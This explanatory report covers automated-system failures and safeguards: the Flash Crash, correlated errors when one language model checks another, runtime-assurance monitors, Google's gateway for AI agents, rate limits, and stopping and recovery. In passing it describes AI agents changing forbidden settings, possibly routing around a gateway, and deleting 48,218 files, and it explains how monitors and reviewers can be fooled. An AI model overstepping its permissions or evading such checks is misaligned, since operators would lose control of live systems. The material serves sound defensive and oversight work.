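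The rule used trading volume as a sign of how many contracts the market could absorb. That is often reasonable, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They don't want to hold many contracts for long, so they soon began to sell. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the report found that between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The report called this "hot potato" trading.

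A simplified model shows how such a rule can feed itself. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m trades within a minute, counting the program's own sale. The program then sells 0.09 × m more contracts in the next minute because of it. If m is 5, each sale leads to 0.45 further sales, and the feedback raises the program's total selling by a factor of

1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8

If m is above about 11 (1 ÷ 0.09), each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the selling accelerates until the program has sold everything or something interrupts it. The calculation is the same as for a cascade of failures. Nobody has published a value of m for that afternoon, so we can use the model to explain how the loop works but not to estimate how strong it was.

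The fall also spread from futures to shares. Traders who profit from small price differences between the two bought the cheaper E-minis and sold the corresponding shares. This trading normally keeps the two prices in line, but this time it also carried the selling pressure into the share market.

By 2:45:28, buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of automatic sales would otherwise push the price outside a set range, six index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no sale could take place. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it does at the start of the day. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

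In the 20 minutes after 2:40, more than 20,000 trades in individual shares took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40 at 2:46, sold for one cent at 2:49 and were back near their old price a minute later.

The selling program followed a fixed rule and wasn't AI. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the other trading programs used machine learning, because their owners keep the designs secret, but the official account doesn't depend on any of them having used it.

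### What caused the crash

Investigators still disagree about how much the large sale mattered on the afternoon of 6 May, and nobody can test what would have happened without it. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the emphasis on the seller, its customer. It pointed out that the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising. The second point matches the official figures, in which the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

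CME Group had a commercial interest in showing that its market worked properly, but the first figure still needs an explanation. The one-minute delay in the rule may explain part of it. If volume doubles within a minute, a program that sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume accounts for only 4.5 per cent of current volume. A small share of the volume also doesn't prove a small effect when most of the other trades are the same contracts being resold repeatedly.

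High-frequency traders were also suspected. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini transaction from that day and the three days before. They found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and price changes stayed the same as prices fell, so the programs seem to have behaved normally. But all the traders acting as short-term middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, 8 per cent of what the fund wanted to sell, so their normal trading could not absorb the order. An early version of this study helped shape the official report, so the two are not independent evidence.

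In 2015, the American authorities named a London trader, Navinder Sarao, as another cause of the crash. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a form of manipulation called spoofing. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that these orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell orders on display. It also reports that he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers, which is less than admitting that he caused the crash. The program's orders were gone by 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute or two before the steep fall began, although they could have discouraged buyers earlier.

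Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, another paper with that title, call it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the collapse. They reconstructed the full list of buy and sell orders, millisecond by millisecond. Sarao's orders were far from the current price, and they found that imbalances between buy and sell orders at that distance had little or no effect on later prices. They consider the official explanation consistent with the data. They concede that if some trading programs were searching for distant imbalances, nobody could now rule out that Sarao's orders influenced them.

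Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the pause caused the recovery. During the crash, reports of trades in a large share fund reached the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these trades as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data and returned when they could. Aldrich and colleagues describe this idea as preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. The case for the pause remains strong because the E-mini's price turned within seconds of it, but the pause and the labelling happened so close together that their effects can't be separated from one episode.

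A third paper with the main title *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, offers suggestive evidence that the usual trading between futures and shares broke down, which would have left the fund selling to buyers in only one market. One of its co-authors writes in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause is still not understood. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* questions the search for a single culprit, since markets have the complexity and tight coupling that Perrow described in nuclear plants. The evidence best supports a combination of a thin market, a large order and many programs that reacted to one another. There is much weaker evidence on whether the market would have crashed if any one of these had been absent.

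### When backups fail together

Organisations often add a second controller to catch the first one's failures. Suppose each of two controllers fails in 1 per cent of cases. If their failures are independent, both fail in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01 per cent of cases. Now suppose a tenth of each controller's failures have a shared cause, such as a faulty sensor that both rely on. The shared cause makes both fail in 0.1 per cent of cases. Each also fails separately in 0.9 per cent of cases, so the total is about

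0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108

or 0.11 per cent. A company that assumed independence would expect one joint failure in 10,000 cases and get about 11.

Shared failures account for most of this rate, so reducing them helps more than adding another controller. A third controller with the same weakness would lower the rate only from 0.108 to just over 0.100 per cent. Cutting the shared portion of failures from a tenth to a hundredth would lower it to about 0.02 per cent, even if each controller failed as often as before.

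Separately written programs can share faults too, as Butler and Finelli warned. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The researchers ran each program on a million test cases, and the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs were harder to handle, and different students made mistakes on them.

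### One language model checking another

Language models have more in common than those students' programs did. Their developers train them with similar methods on much of the same text, and sometimes on other models' output.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures differed.

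Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it.

Suppose one model answers 1,000 questions about a system and gets 100 wrong. A second model answers the same questions, and a person looks at every disagreement. A company might assume that the models make errors independently. If the second model then gets 10 of those 100 questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the first on a third of them, about 3 mistakes go unnoticed. But hard questions tend to be hard for both models. If the second model gets 40 of the 100 wrong and gives the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, 24 mistakes go unnoticed rather than the 3 the company expected. The second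 model is still useful, because it catches the other 76.

The agreement figure may overstate the problem. Some exam questions have a wrong answer in the key, so two models that both answer them correctly will appear to share an error. This distorts the figure more for accurate models, because they make fewer real mistakes. Answering exam questions is also very different from deciding whether to drain a data centre. A model that checks a proposed action may do better than one that has to find the action itself, or worse if the first model's confident explanation misleads it.

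A company can measure how much two models' errors overlap on its own work by collecting cases the first model got wrong and counting how many the second one catches. The second model's overall accuracy is a poor measure of this. If only 10 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, a checker that approves every proposal is 99 per cent accurate but catches none of the harmful ones. Buying the second model from another supplier should help somewhat, but errors are correlated between suppliers too, so they probably won't be close to independent. Separate equipment, such as a traffic counter, is less likely to make the same mistakes as the models.

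### Interacting AI in power grids and markets

Most work on groups of AI controllers is still argument and simulation. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, look for behaviour that arises when many agents interact and that nobody could deduce from one agent alone. They reviewed existing studies and built two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare. In the grid scenario, AI agents that trade electricity may follow one another and make prices swing, or keep prices high without agreeing to.

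Home batteries offer an example of the first pattern. Suppose 100,000 homes let similar agents charge their batteries when electricity is cheap. At 2 a.m. the price drops, and every agent starts charging at 5 kilowatts. Together they add 500 megawatts of demand, about as much as a medium-sized power station produces. The price jumps, the agents all stop charging, and the price drops again, even though each agent made a sensible choice for its household. On a real grid, differences between homes, limits in the contracts and slower price changes would dampen these swings, but we can't tell how much from a hypothetical example.

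Darius and colleagues also describe disorder among agents of different kinds. Variety therefore helps mainly against shared errors. It doesn't prevent feedback loops like the one in the Flash Crash, where traders followed quite different strategies.

Thapa and colleagues are more concerned with what AI systems have in common. Even different products may rely on the same model, data source or cloud provider. The calculation above shows why a small common cause would matter, but a literature review can't establish how many companies share one.

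Simulations can test whether a mechanism is possible. Aldrich and colleagues built one that produces sudden crashes without any news, and the chance of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders to slower investors who care about what the shares are worth. They note that other models could also explain the data. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set competing prices in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than competition would normally allow and to punish a rival that cut its price.

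Some evidence on pricing also comes from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted it. This fits the simulated result, since a program can learn to avoid a price war only if its rivals respond predictably. But the researchers couldn't see which stations had the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They also couldn't inspect the programs, so they couldn't tell whether the stations were using AI that had learned to keep prices high or simpler rules with the same effect.

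## Technical limits on what the system can do

Nobody can guarantee that an AI agent will keep to its task, or that a person will step in quickly enough when it doesn't. Engineers can still limit the damage by putting a simpler component between the agent and the live system to restrict what the agent's commands can do. Safety then depends mainly on that component, which people can check.

The computer scientist Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two programs that sort lists. One is fast but too complicated to verify, while the other is slow but simple enough that engineers can prove it works. The computer runs the fast program first, with a time limit. The result is easy to check, because another small program can read through the list once and test whether each item is in order. If the fast program takes too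 long or gets the order wrong, the slow one does the job, so a fault in the fast program can waste time but can't produce a wrong answer.

The check has to cover more than the order, because a program that deleted every item but one would also return an ordered list. Sha's design therefore lets the fast program rearrange items but not change, add or delete them.

Engineers often cannot tell whether a command to a moving machine is correct, but they can ask whether the machine could still recover after carrying it out. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make recovery impossible and accept the rest.

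### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance applies this rule while a machine is operating. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and others developed in the 1990s. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, sets out a similar arrangement, mainly for drones. It works in a repeating cycle:

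1. An untrusted controller proposes a command. It may be a learned model, commercial software that its makers didn't develop to aviation standards, or a person.
2. An input manager checks the sensor readings for missing, impossible or inconsistent values.
3. A safety monitor checks whether the aircraft is still within a threshold that leaves the backup enough room to keep it safe.
4. If it is, a switch passes the command on. Otherwise, the switch connects a verified backup, which ASTM calls a recovery function.
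5. When the danger has passed, the monitor may return control to the untrusted controller.

In one well-documented rescue, the untrusted controller was a pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. A conventional automatic system called Auto GCAS, which didn't need information about why the pilot had stopped flying, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

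When a developer changes the model in an AI controller, earlier test results for the controller go out of date. A safety monitor that doesn't depend on the controller's internal workings still works the same way, so engineers can replace the controller without verifying the monitor again.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, switch and backup in a runtime assurance system must meet the standard that the untrusted function would otherwise have had to meet. ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

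### When the monitor has to switch

A monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time, so a monitor that waits until the last few feet is useless.

Suppose a driverless van is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its backup applies the brakes, which slow it by 5 metres per second every second. With speed v and braking a, the van needs

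v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 metres

to stop. But the brakes don't act at once. Suppose the next check may be 0.1 seconds away, the sensor reading is 0.2 seconds old, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. During this half-second delay, t, the van travels another 10 metres at constant speed, for a total of 50.

Even that is too optimistic, because the untrusted controller is still driving during the delay and might accelerate. If the engine can add up to b = 3 metres per second every second, the monitor has to allow for

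vt + ½bt² + (v + bt)²/(2a) = 10 + 0.4 + 46.2 = 56.6 metres

| Speed (m/s) | Braking alone | With a half-second delay | If the van also accelerates during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 m | 15 m | 18.6 m |
| 20 | 40 m | 50 m | 56.6 m |
| 30 | 90 m | 105 m | 114.6 m |

The same method works for more complicated machines. Engineers work out the states from which the backup can recover, then shrink that set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains.

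The calculation is only as accurate as its assumptions about the backup. On a wet road that halves the braking, the van needs about 103 metres. A monitor set for a dry road will switch at 56.6 metres, and the van will hit the wall at about 15 metres per second. If the monitor is always set for a wet road, it will interrupt the controller 46 metres too early on dry days. Context-aware designs are meant to reduce these early interruptions, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that simple checks calculated in advance still depend on the accuracy of the underlying mathematics and can become overcautious.

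An overly cautious system can lead its users to turn it off, which removes its protection. When the US Air Force developed Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. They also ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, which Hobbs and colleagues say was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

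The timing problem is similar for traffic between data centres. Suppose the Frankfurt data centre can handle 100 units of traffic, a controller can add at most 2 units a minute, and stopping the flow takes 4 minutes. The monitor has to act by the time Frankfurt reaches 92, because up to 8 more units could arrive before the flow stops. At that point, a graph of Frankfurt's load would still look normal.

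### When there is no safe backup

Runtime assurance works only in conditions where a monitor can detect the danger and a backup can deal with it. ASTM calls these conditions the system's coverage and doesn't allow operation outside them. In a German study of cargo drones, the backup ended the flight if the aircraft left its permitted area. Ending the flight is reasonable over empty countryside, but it could kill someone if the aircraft is over a city.

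An agent that repairs online services is harder to limit safely than a self-driving van. The van can usually stop, but if a monitor stops an agent that is repairing a database, the database stays broken. The company needs the agent because no simple, verified program can finish an unfamiliar repair. Limits on AI agents therefore mostly block commands or pass them to a person, and the person has to act in the time that remains.

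Engineers may not have to verify the backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that software can check the backup's commands while the system runs. In one case study, F-16s provably avoided collisions even though their neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. But the check has to predict where each command will lead. Engineers have good equations for the motion of an aircraft, but nothing comparable for a large online service whose software changes every day.

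### Google's gateway for AI agents

Google doesn't let its agents run commands directly on live systems. Their requests go through a gateway called Actus, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe as a control layer with deterministic limits. Suppose AI Operator, the company's incident-response agent, wants to drain Dublin. Google's safeguards apply at several points:

| Safeguard | What it does | Assumption it replaces | Cost |
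|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Gives the agent its own account, with permissions only on demand | The agent will use an engineer's powers as she would | More accounts and permissions to manage |
| Restricted tool list | Offers only approved tools, such as draining traffic or adding capacity | The agent won't choose a destructive command | The agent can't make an unusual repair |
| Dry run | Predicts the effect without changing anything | The agent has predicted the effect correctly | Every tool needs a realistic test mode |
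| Capacity and conflict checks | Look for spare capacity, an open incident and other actions in progress | The agent knows the state of the whole system | Delay, and rules that need updating |
| Downgrade to human approval | Sends a risky request to an engineer | The agent will recognise an unusual situation | Interruptions and a slower response |
| Emergency stop | Lets engineers pause actions, block new ones or withdraw L3 authority everywhere | Engineers can stop each agent separately | Useful repairs stop too |

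The capacity check applies no matter who makes the request. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want tools that cannot take down production on their own, whether a person or an agent calls them. Such a tool would block the deletion of a live environment no matter who had decided on it, so disputes like the one over Kiro would matter less.

The gateway records each change under the agent's own identity, so investigators can distinguish the agent's actions from the engineers'. CISA and its partner agencies recommend a similar practice for industrial equipment.

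Sending risky requests to people for review can produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the gateway flags 9 of the harmful requests and 5 per cent of the 990 good ones. The engineers then receive about 58 requests, about 49 of them harmless. If they get used to approving the harmless ones, they may approve some of the 9 harmful ones as well. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would reduce the total to about 19, nearly half of them harmful, which would make careful reading much easier to justify.

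Google hasn't published either rate, and its paper doesn't explain how the gateway calculates the risk score that triggers a downgrade. If a learned model produces the score, that part of the gateway may be as hard to verify as the agent.

In the Incident-Arena benchmark, about 15 per cent of attempts failed because the agent changed a forbidden setting, which gives a rough idea of how often such limits would matter. A gateway with the same rules could have refused those changes, although some agents might then have tried another route. The benchmark didn't measure how many useful repairs a gateway would have blocked.

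### Making mistakes smaller

Other limits are designed on the assumption that some harmful commands will get through. They restrict how much damage those commands can do, and don't require a judgement about each command.

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires, so nobody has to assume that it won't use others. Time limits restrict it further. If 20 tasks a year require permission to delete files, and the agent gets it for ten minutes each time, it holds the permission for 200 minutes a year instead of all 525,600. But somebody has to know what a task requires before it starts. During an outage, an engineer may discover halfway through the repair that the agent needs access to another system, and users have to wait while she arranges it.

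Rate limits remove the need to assume that somebody will notice a mistake immediately, because the damage can't exceed the permitted rate multiplied by the time until someone stops the agent. In the Reddit story about the coding agent that deleted 48,218 files in under two minutes, a limit of 100 deletions a minute would have kept the loss to about 200 files in the same time. But a legitimate clean-up of 48,218 files would take eight hours under that limit. The limit also has to apply to all agents together, because fifty agents that each stay within it could delete 5,000 files a minute.

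Staged rollout sends a change to a small part of the system first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong, so operators don't have to assume that tests have found every serious fault. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without staging it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million machines. The fault was an ordinary software error, unrelated to AI. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing this type of update in stages.

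Each stage has to last long enough to reveal a fault. Suppose a service answers a million requests an hour, and a new version handles 1 per cent of them. If the new version fails once in 10,000 requests, it will fail an average of once an hour. The company would have to wait about three hours for a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure, and somebody would still have to notice it. An urgent security fix has to wait just as long unless the company skips the stages.

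Google expects these waits to become a bottleneck as AI increases the number of code changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose automated checks of the live service that can assess each stage faster. Faster checks would help catch faults that appear under normal use, but they can't reveal a fault that appears only under a rare combination of conditions. Microsoft's July 2026 fix had been running worldwide for more than three months before it caused an outage.

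If an agent's actions can be undone, its operators do not have to assume that its decisions were right. A storage system can hide deleted files for 30 days before erasing them, so a mistaken deletion causes only a delay while the files are restored. Google also recommends feature flags, which are settings that turn off part of a program without replacing all of it. Keeping deleted files takes up space and may conflict with a promise to erase personal data. Some actions, such as sending an email or giving a patient a drug, cannot be undone.

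If an AI system is isolated, its operators don't have to assume that a failure will stay local. For factories and power stations, CISA recommends sending data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the network that runs the equipment. A compromised or mistaken model then can't send a command to a valve. However, the AI may work from older data and can only advise.

If a company wants AI to control the valve, it can add a separate safety device. A mechanical relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, regardless of the controller's commands. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report on AI and functional safety that covers non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. CISA also wants operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional control.

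### How the limits fail

A monitor is little help if it shares the controller's bad sensor. Suppose the van is travelling at 20 metres per second but its speed sensor reads 15. The monitor will wait until the wall is 35 metres away before intervening, the right distance for the lower speed. The van will hit the wall at nearly 15 metres per second, even though the monitor and the controller both followed their rules.

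ASTM's input manager is meant to catch incorrect measurements by comparing independent ones. If a van gets 20 metres closer to a wall every second, a speed reading of 15 metres per second can't be right. The designer still has to decide what the system should do when measurements disagree. Auto GCAS doesn't intervene if a system it depends on has failed, because with bad navigation data it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This prevents a dangerous manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected.

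Software faults can disable the safeguard too. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that if both run on one computer, a fault in the operating system can crash the monitor or the backup, and the guarantee is lost. Separate hardware avoids this but adds equipment to buy and maintain.

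During routine maintenance at Facebook in October 2021, a command meant to assess the capacity of the network between its data centres disconnected them all. The company had a tool that was supposed to block such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through. Facebook's account of the incident does not mention AI.

Commands that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose five sites can each handle 100 units and are each carrying 75. One agent asks to drain Dublin and another asks to drain Madrid. Each request passes the capacity check, because the remaining four sites would carry 93.75 each. If both checks finish before either drain begins, the gateway approves both, and three sites have to carry 125 each. Google's check for concurrent actions addresses this. The gateway could also reserve the spare capacity as soon as it approves a drain, though other agents would then have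 to wait.

Small changes can also add up over months. Suppose a rule lets a cost-saving agent remove up to 2 per cent of a service's servers each week. If the agent removes the full 2 per cent every week, only about 35 per cent will be left after a year (0.98⁵²). The rule needs to set a minimum number of servers as well as a maximum weekly change.

A rule may leave out a hazard. Auto GCAS keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground but not other aircraft, so the Air Force developed a separate system for midair collisions. A capacity check could approve draining traffic from Dublin because the other cities have plenty of room, even though a payment service runs only in Dublin. A dry run might reveal the problem, but only if its model includes the payment service. Adding rules closes known gaps but complicates the safeguard, which may eventually become nearly as hard to verify as the controller.

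Safeguards can also spread a failure. If each overloaded site shuts down to protect itself, its traffic moves to the remaining sites and overloads them. During the Facebook outage, the servers that publish the company's internet addresses withdrew from the network because they couldn't reach the data centres. That is sensible when one server loses contact and others can take its place. This time all of them lost contact and withdrew, so nobody could find Facebook's services even though the address servers still worked.

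Amazon had a similar problem in its October 2025 outage, when automatic health checks removed working capacity. It said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger a failover. Mistaken health checks will then take fewer healthy machines out of service, but when machines really are broken, some users will keep reaching them for longer.

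## Stopping the system and taking back control

When a harmful command gets past the technical limits, a person or another program has to stop the controller and repair the damage. Stopping is itself a control action, so it can be unsafe in the same ways as any other command. An engineer can stop the controller too late, at a bad moment, or because of a false alarm. She can also restart it before the fault is fixed.

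### Safe states

A system is easiest to stop when it has a safe state, a condition it can stay in without causing harm. A driverless car is in a safe state when parked at the kerb, but not when stopped in the middle of a junction, where it blocks traffic, possibly including ambulances.

An aircraft has no safe state until it lands, so if the autopilot switches off, someone has to fly. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* mentions Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot, which was conventional automation, disconnected. The pilots misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and held its nose up until it stalled. It hit the water less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

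A power grid also has to keep running, because people depend on it and restarting it is slow. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. After a blackout, operators first start the few that don't, such as some hydroelectric plants, and then gradually reconnect lines, other stations and customers. The Iberian grid collapsed in about half a minute in April 2025, but operators needed roughly 15 hours to restore Spain's transmission network.

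Stopping can also leave work half done. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts from Frankfurt to Madrid by copying each one and deleting the original, and an engineer stops it after 6,000. Madrid now has 6,000 of the accounts and Frankfurt has the other 4,000, so neither site can serve every customer. To finish or reverse the move, the engineer needs a record of which accounts the agent moved. If the agent had kept all the originals until the end, the company could have kept using Frankfurt.

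### Six steps of recovery

Suppose an agent wrongly drains Dublin at the evening peak. Recovery has six steps:

1. Detect the problem, perhaps from the rising load in Frankfurt.
2. Decide to stop the agent. Someone on duty needs the authority to do this without waiting for a manager.
3. Halt the actions in progress. Withdrawing the agent's credentials blocks new commands, but commands already in a queue may still run.
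4. Establish the true state from traffic counters and server logs, since the agent's own report may be wrong.
5. Repair the damage, including any settings the agent changed along the way.
6. Restart in order. The databases come back before the services that need them, users return gradually, and the agent gets its permissions back last.

The first three steps determine how much damage the agent does before it stops:

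loss = r × (t(detect) + t(decide) + t(stop))

Here r is the loss per minute. The cost of the repair, and of the service's absence in the meantime, comes on top.

People often delay stopping an agent because they want to be sure it is causing the fault. Suppose a fault costs $10,000 a minute, and the engineer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the agent is causing it. Each minute she investigates before stopping the agent costs an average of $3,000 (0.3 × $10,000). If stopping a healthy agent costs $6,000, stopping it immediately wastes an average of $4,200 (0.7 × $6,000). Investigating first is cheaper only if she can reliably find out whether the agent is the cause within 1.4 minutes. Few people can do this sum during an emergency, so a company should decide in advance which readings justify a stop.

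### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it couldn't quickly stop a faulty program. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. The program was conventional software, not AI.

The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had updated it for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that began that day. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.

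Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second technician to check, and nobody noticed. The staged release probably couldn't have revealed the mistake, because the scheme's orders didn't begin until 1 August.

That morning, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges after it had filled the customers' orders. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second.

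Knight had received warnings. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Trading opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight's senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account as the market opened. But the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the holdings came from. The monitoring tool also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading.

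In one attempt to repair the system, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This left the old Power Peg code active on all eight servers, and more customer orders triggered it. Undoing the latest change is a common remedy, but they tried it before halting the system or finding out what state it was in.

The average loss was

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

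At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. But the failed repair increased the number of faulty orders, so the first five minutes may have cost less than average, and stopping then might have saved even more.

An automatic stop could have been faster still. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average of $148 million a minute. If all of these positions had passed through that account, a limit that could block orders would have stopped the buildup in about a second. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of another trading group's strategies.

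Stopping SMARS didn't undo its trades. Knight still held $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and would have to buy back $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally used test data in live trading. It fixed the system involved but didn't consider whether other systems could send faulty orders, and the SEC criticised that narrow response. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying most of the findings. This was the first case the SEC brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

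### Restarting under load

Microsoft had particular trouble with the last step of recovery in November 2026, because waiting traffic swamped the servers that engineers brought back. Its automated recovery wasn't designed for such a broad failure, according to Head Topics' *Microsoft November 12 Outage Caused by July Code Change and Failover Cascade*. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* explains that the usual tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly reverse one that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update.

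Engineers began applying the update 15 hours after the outage started. According to El Cronista, they took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again and returned it to the pool. They worked through the servers in groups, which let them see whether one group stayed up before they moved on. Weise reports in *Inside Microsoft’s rush to get back online after a Global Outage* that they also debated how to turn off other services to prevent a "stampeding herd" of new demands.

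Microsoft also had to protect the email that was waiting for delivery. Exchange Online normally retries a message for 24 hours, and the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft extended the retry period to 48 hours, which gave it time to clear the backlog. It found that no business messages were permanently lost.

### AI agents as first responders

An AI agent could shorten several of these steps by responding to an alarm before any engineer is awake. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that companies should have agents respond first and call an engineer only for problems they can't solve. He says companies set their alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers for minor problems. Agents can be called on more freely, so they could investigate small signs that people now ignore, such as a 3 per cent slowdown. They would also gather the evidence before calling anyone.

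Tane is building a company around this idea, so he has a commercial interest in it, but there are early examples of agents in this role. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company uses Claude to investigate failures in the systems that test and release its software. For one class of bug, an engineer and Claude wrote a 617-line guide to how the engineer usually investigates it. Claude also keeps a log of past incidents and reads it before each investigation. This could save a tired engineer a lot of time, although a wrong lesson in the log could mislead every later investigation.

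Hochstein accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but fears they will attempt one beyond their abilities and leave people with a harder problem. He imagines engineers fighting agents that keep repeating failed repairs. People also make faults worse, as Knight's staff did without any AI. A reader pointed out under his post that fast agents might rescue a system that people couldn't reach in time.

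Tane and Hochstein disagree less about approval than they seem to. Tane wants most investigations to end in a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects, though he also allows for automatic repairs. Hochstein's scenario requires agents that are allowed to act without approval. If an engineer approves each repair, the agents can't make one failed repair after another on their own. They could still mislead her, because a specific recommendation tends to make people worse at thinking of other explanations, according to research that Nolan (2023) cites in a talk for reliability engineers.

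Tane suggests that companies wanting to try the idea give an agent read-only access and compare its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks on their noisiest alarm. This tests diagnosis safely and with little effort. If the alarm goes off ten times a day and the agent never misses anything, the 3/n formula puts its rate of missed problems below about 2 per cent for that alarm. But the agent makes no repairs during the test, and a noisy alarm that engineers usually ignore is unlikely to produce the kind of incident that worries Hochstein.

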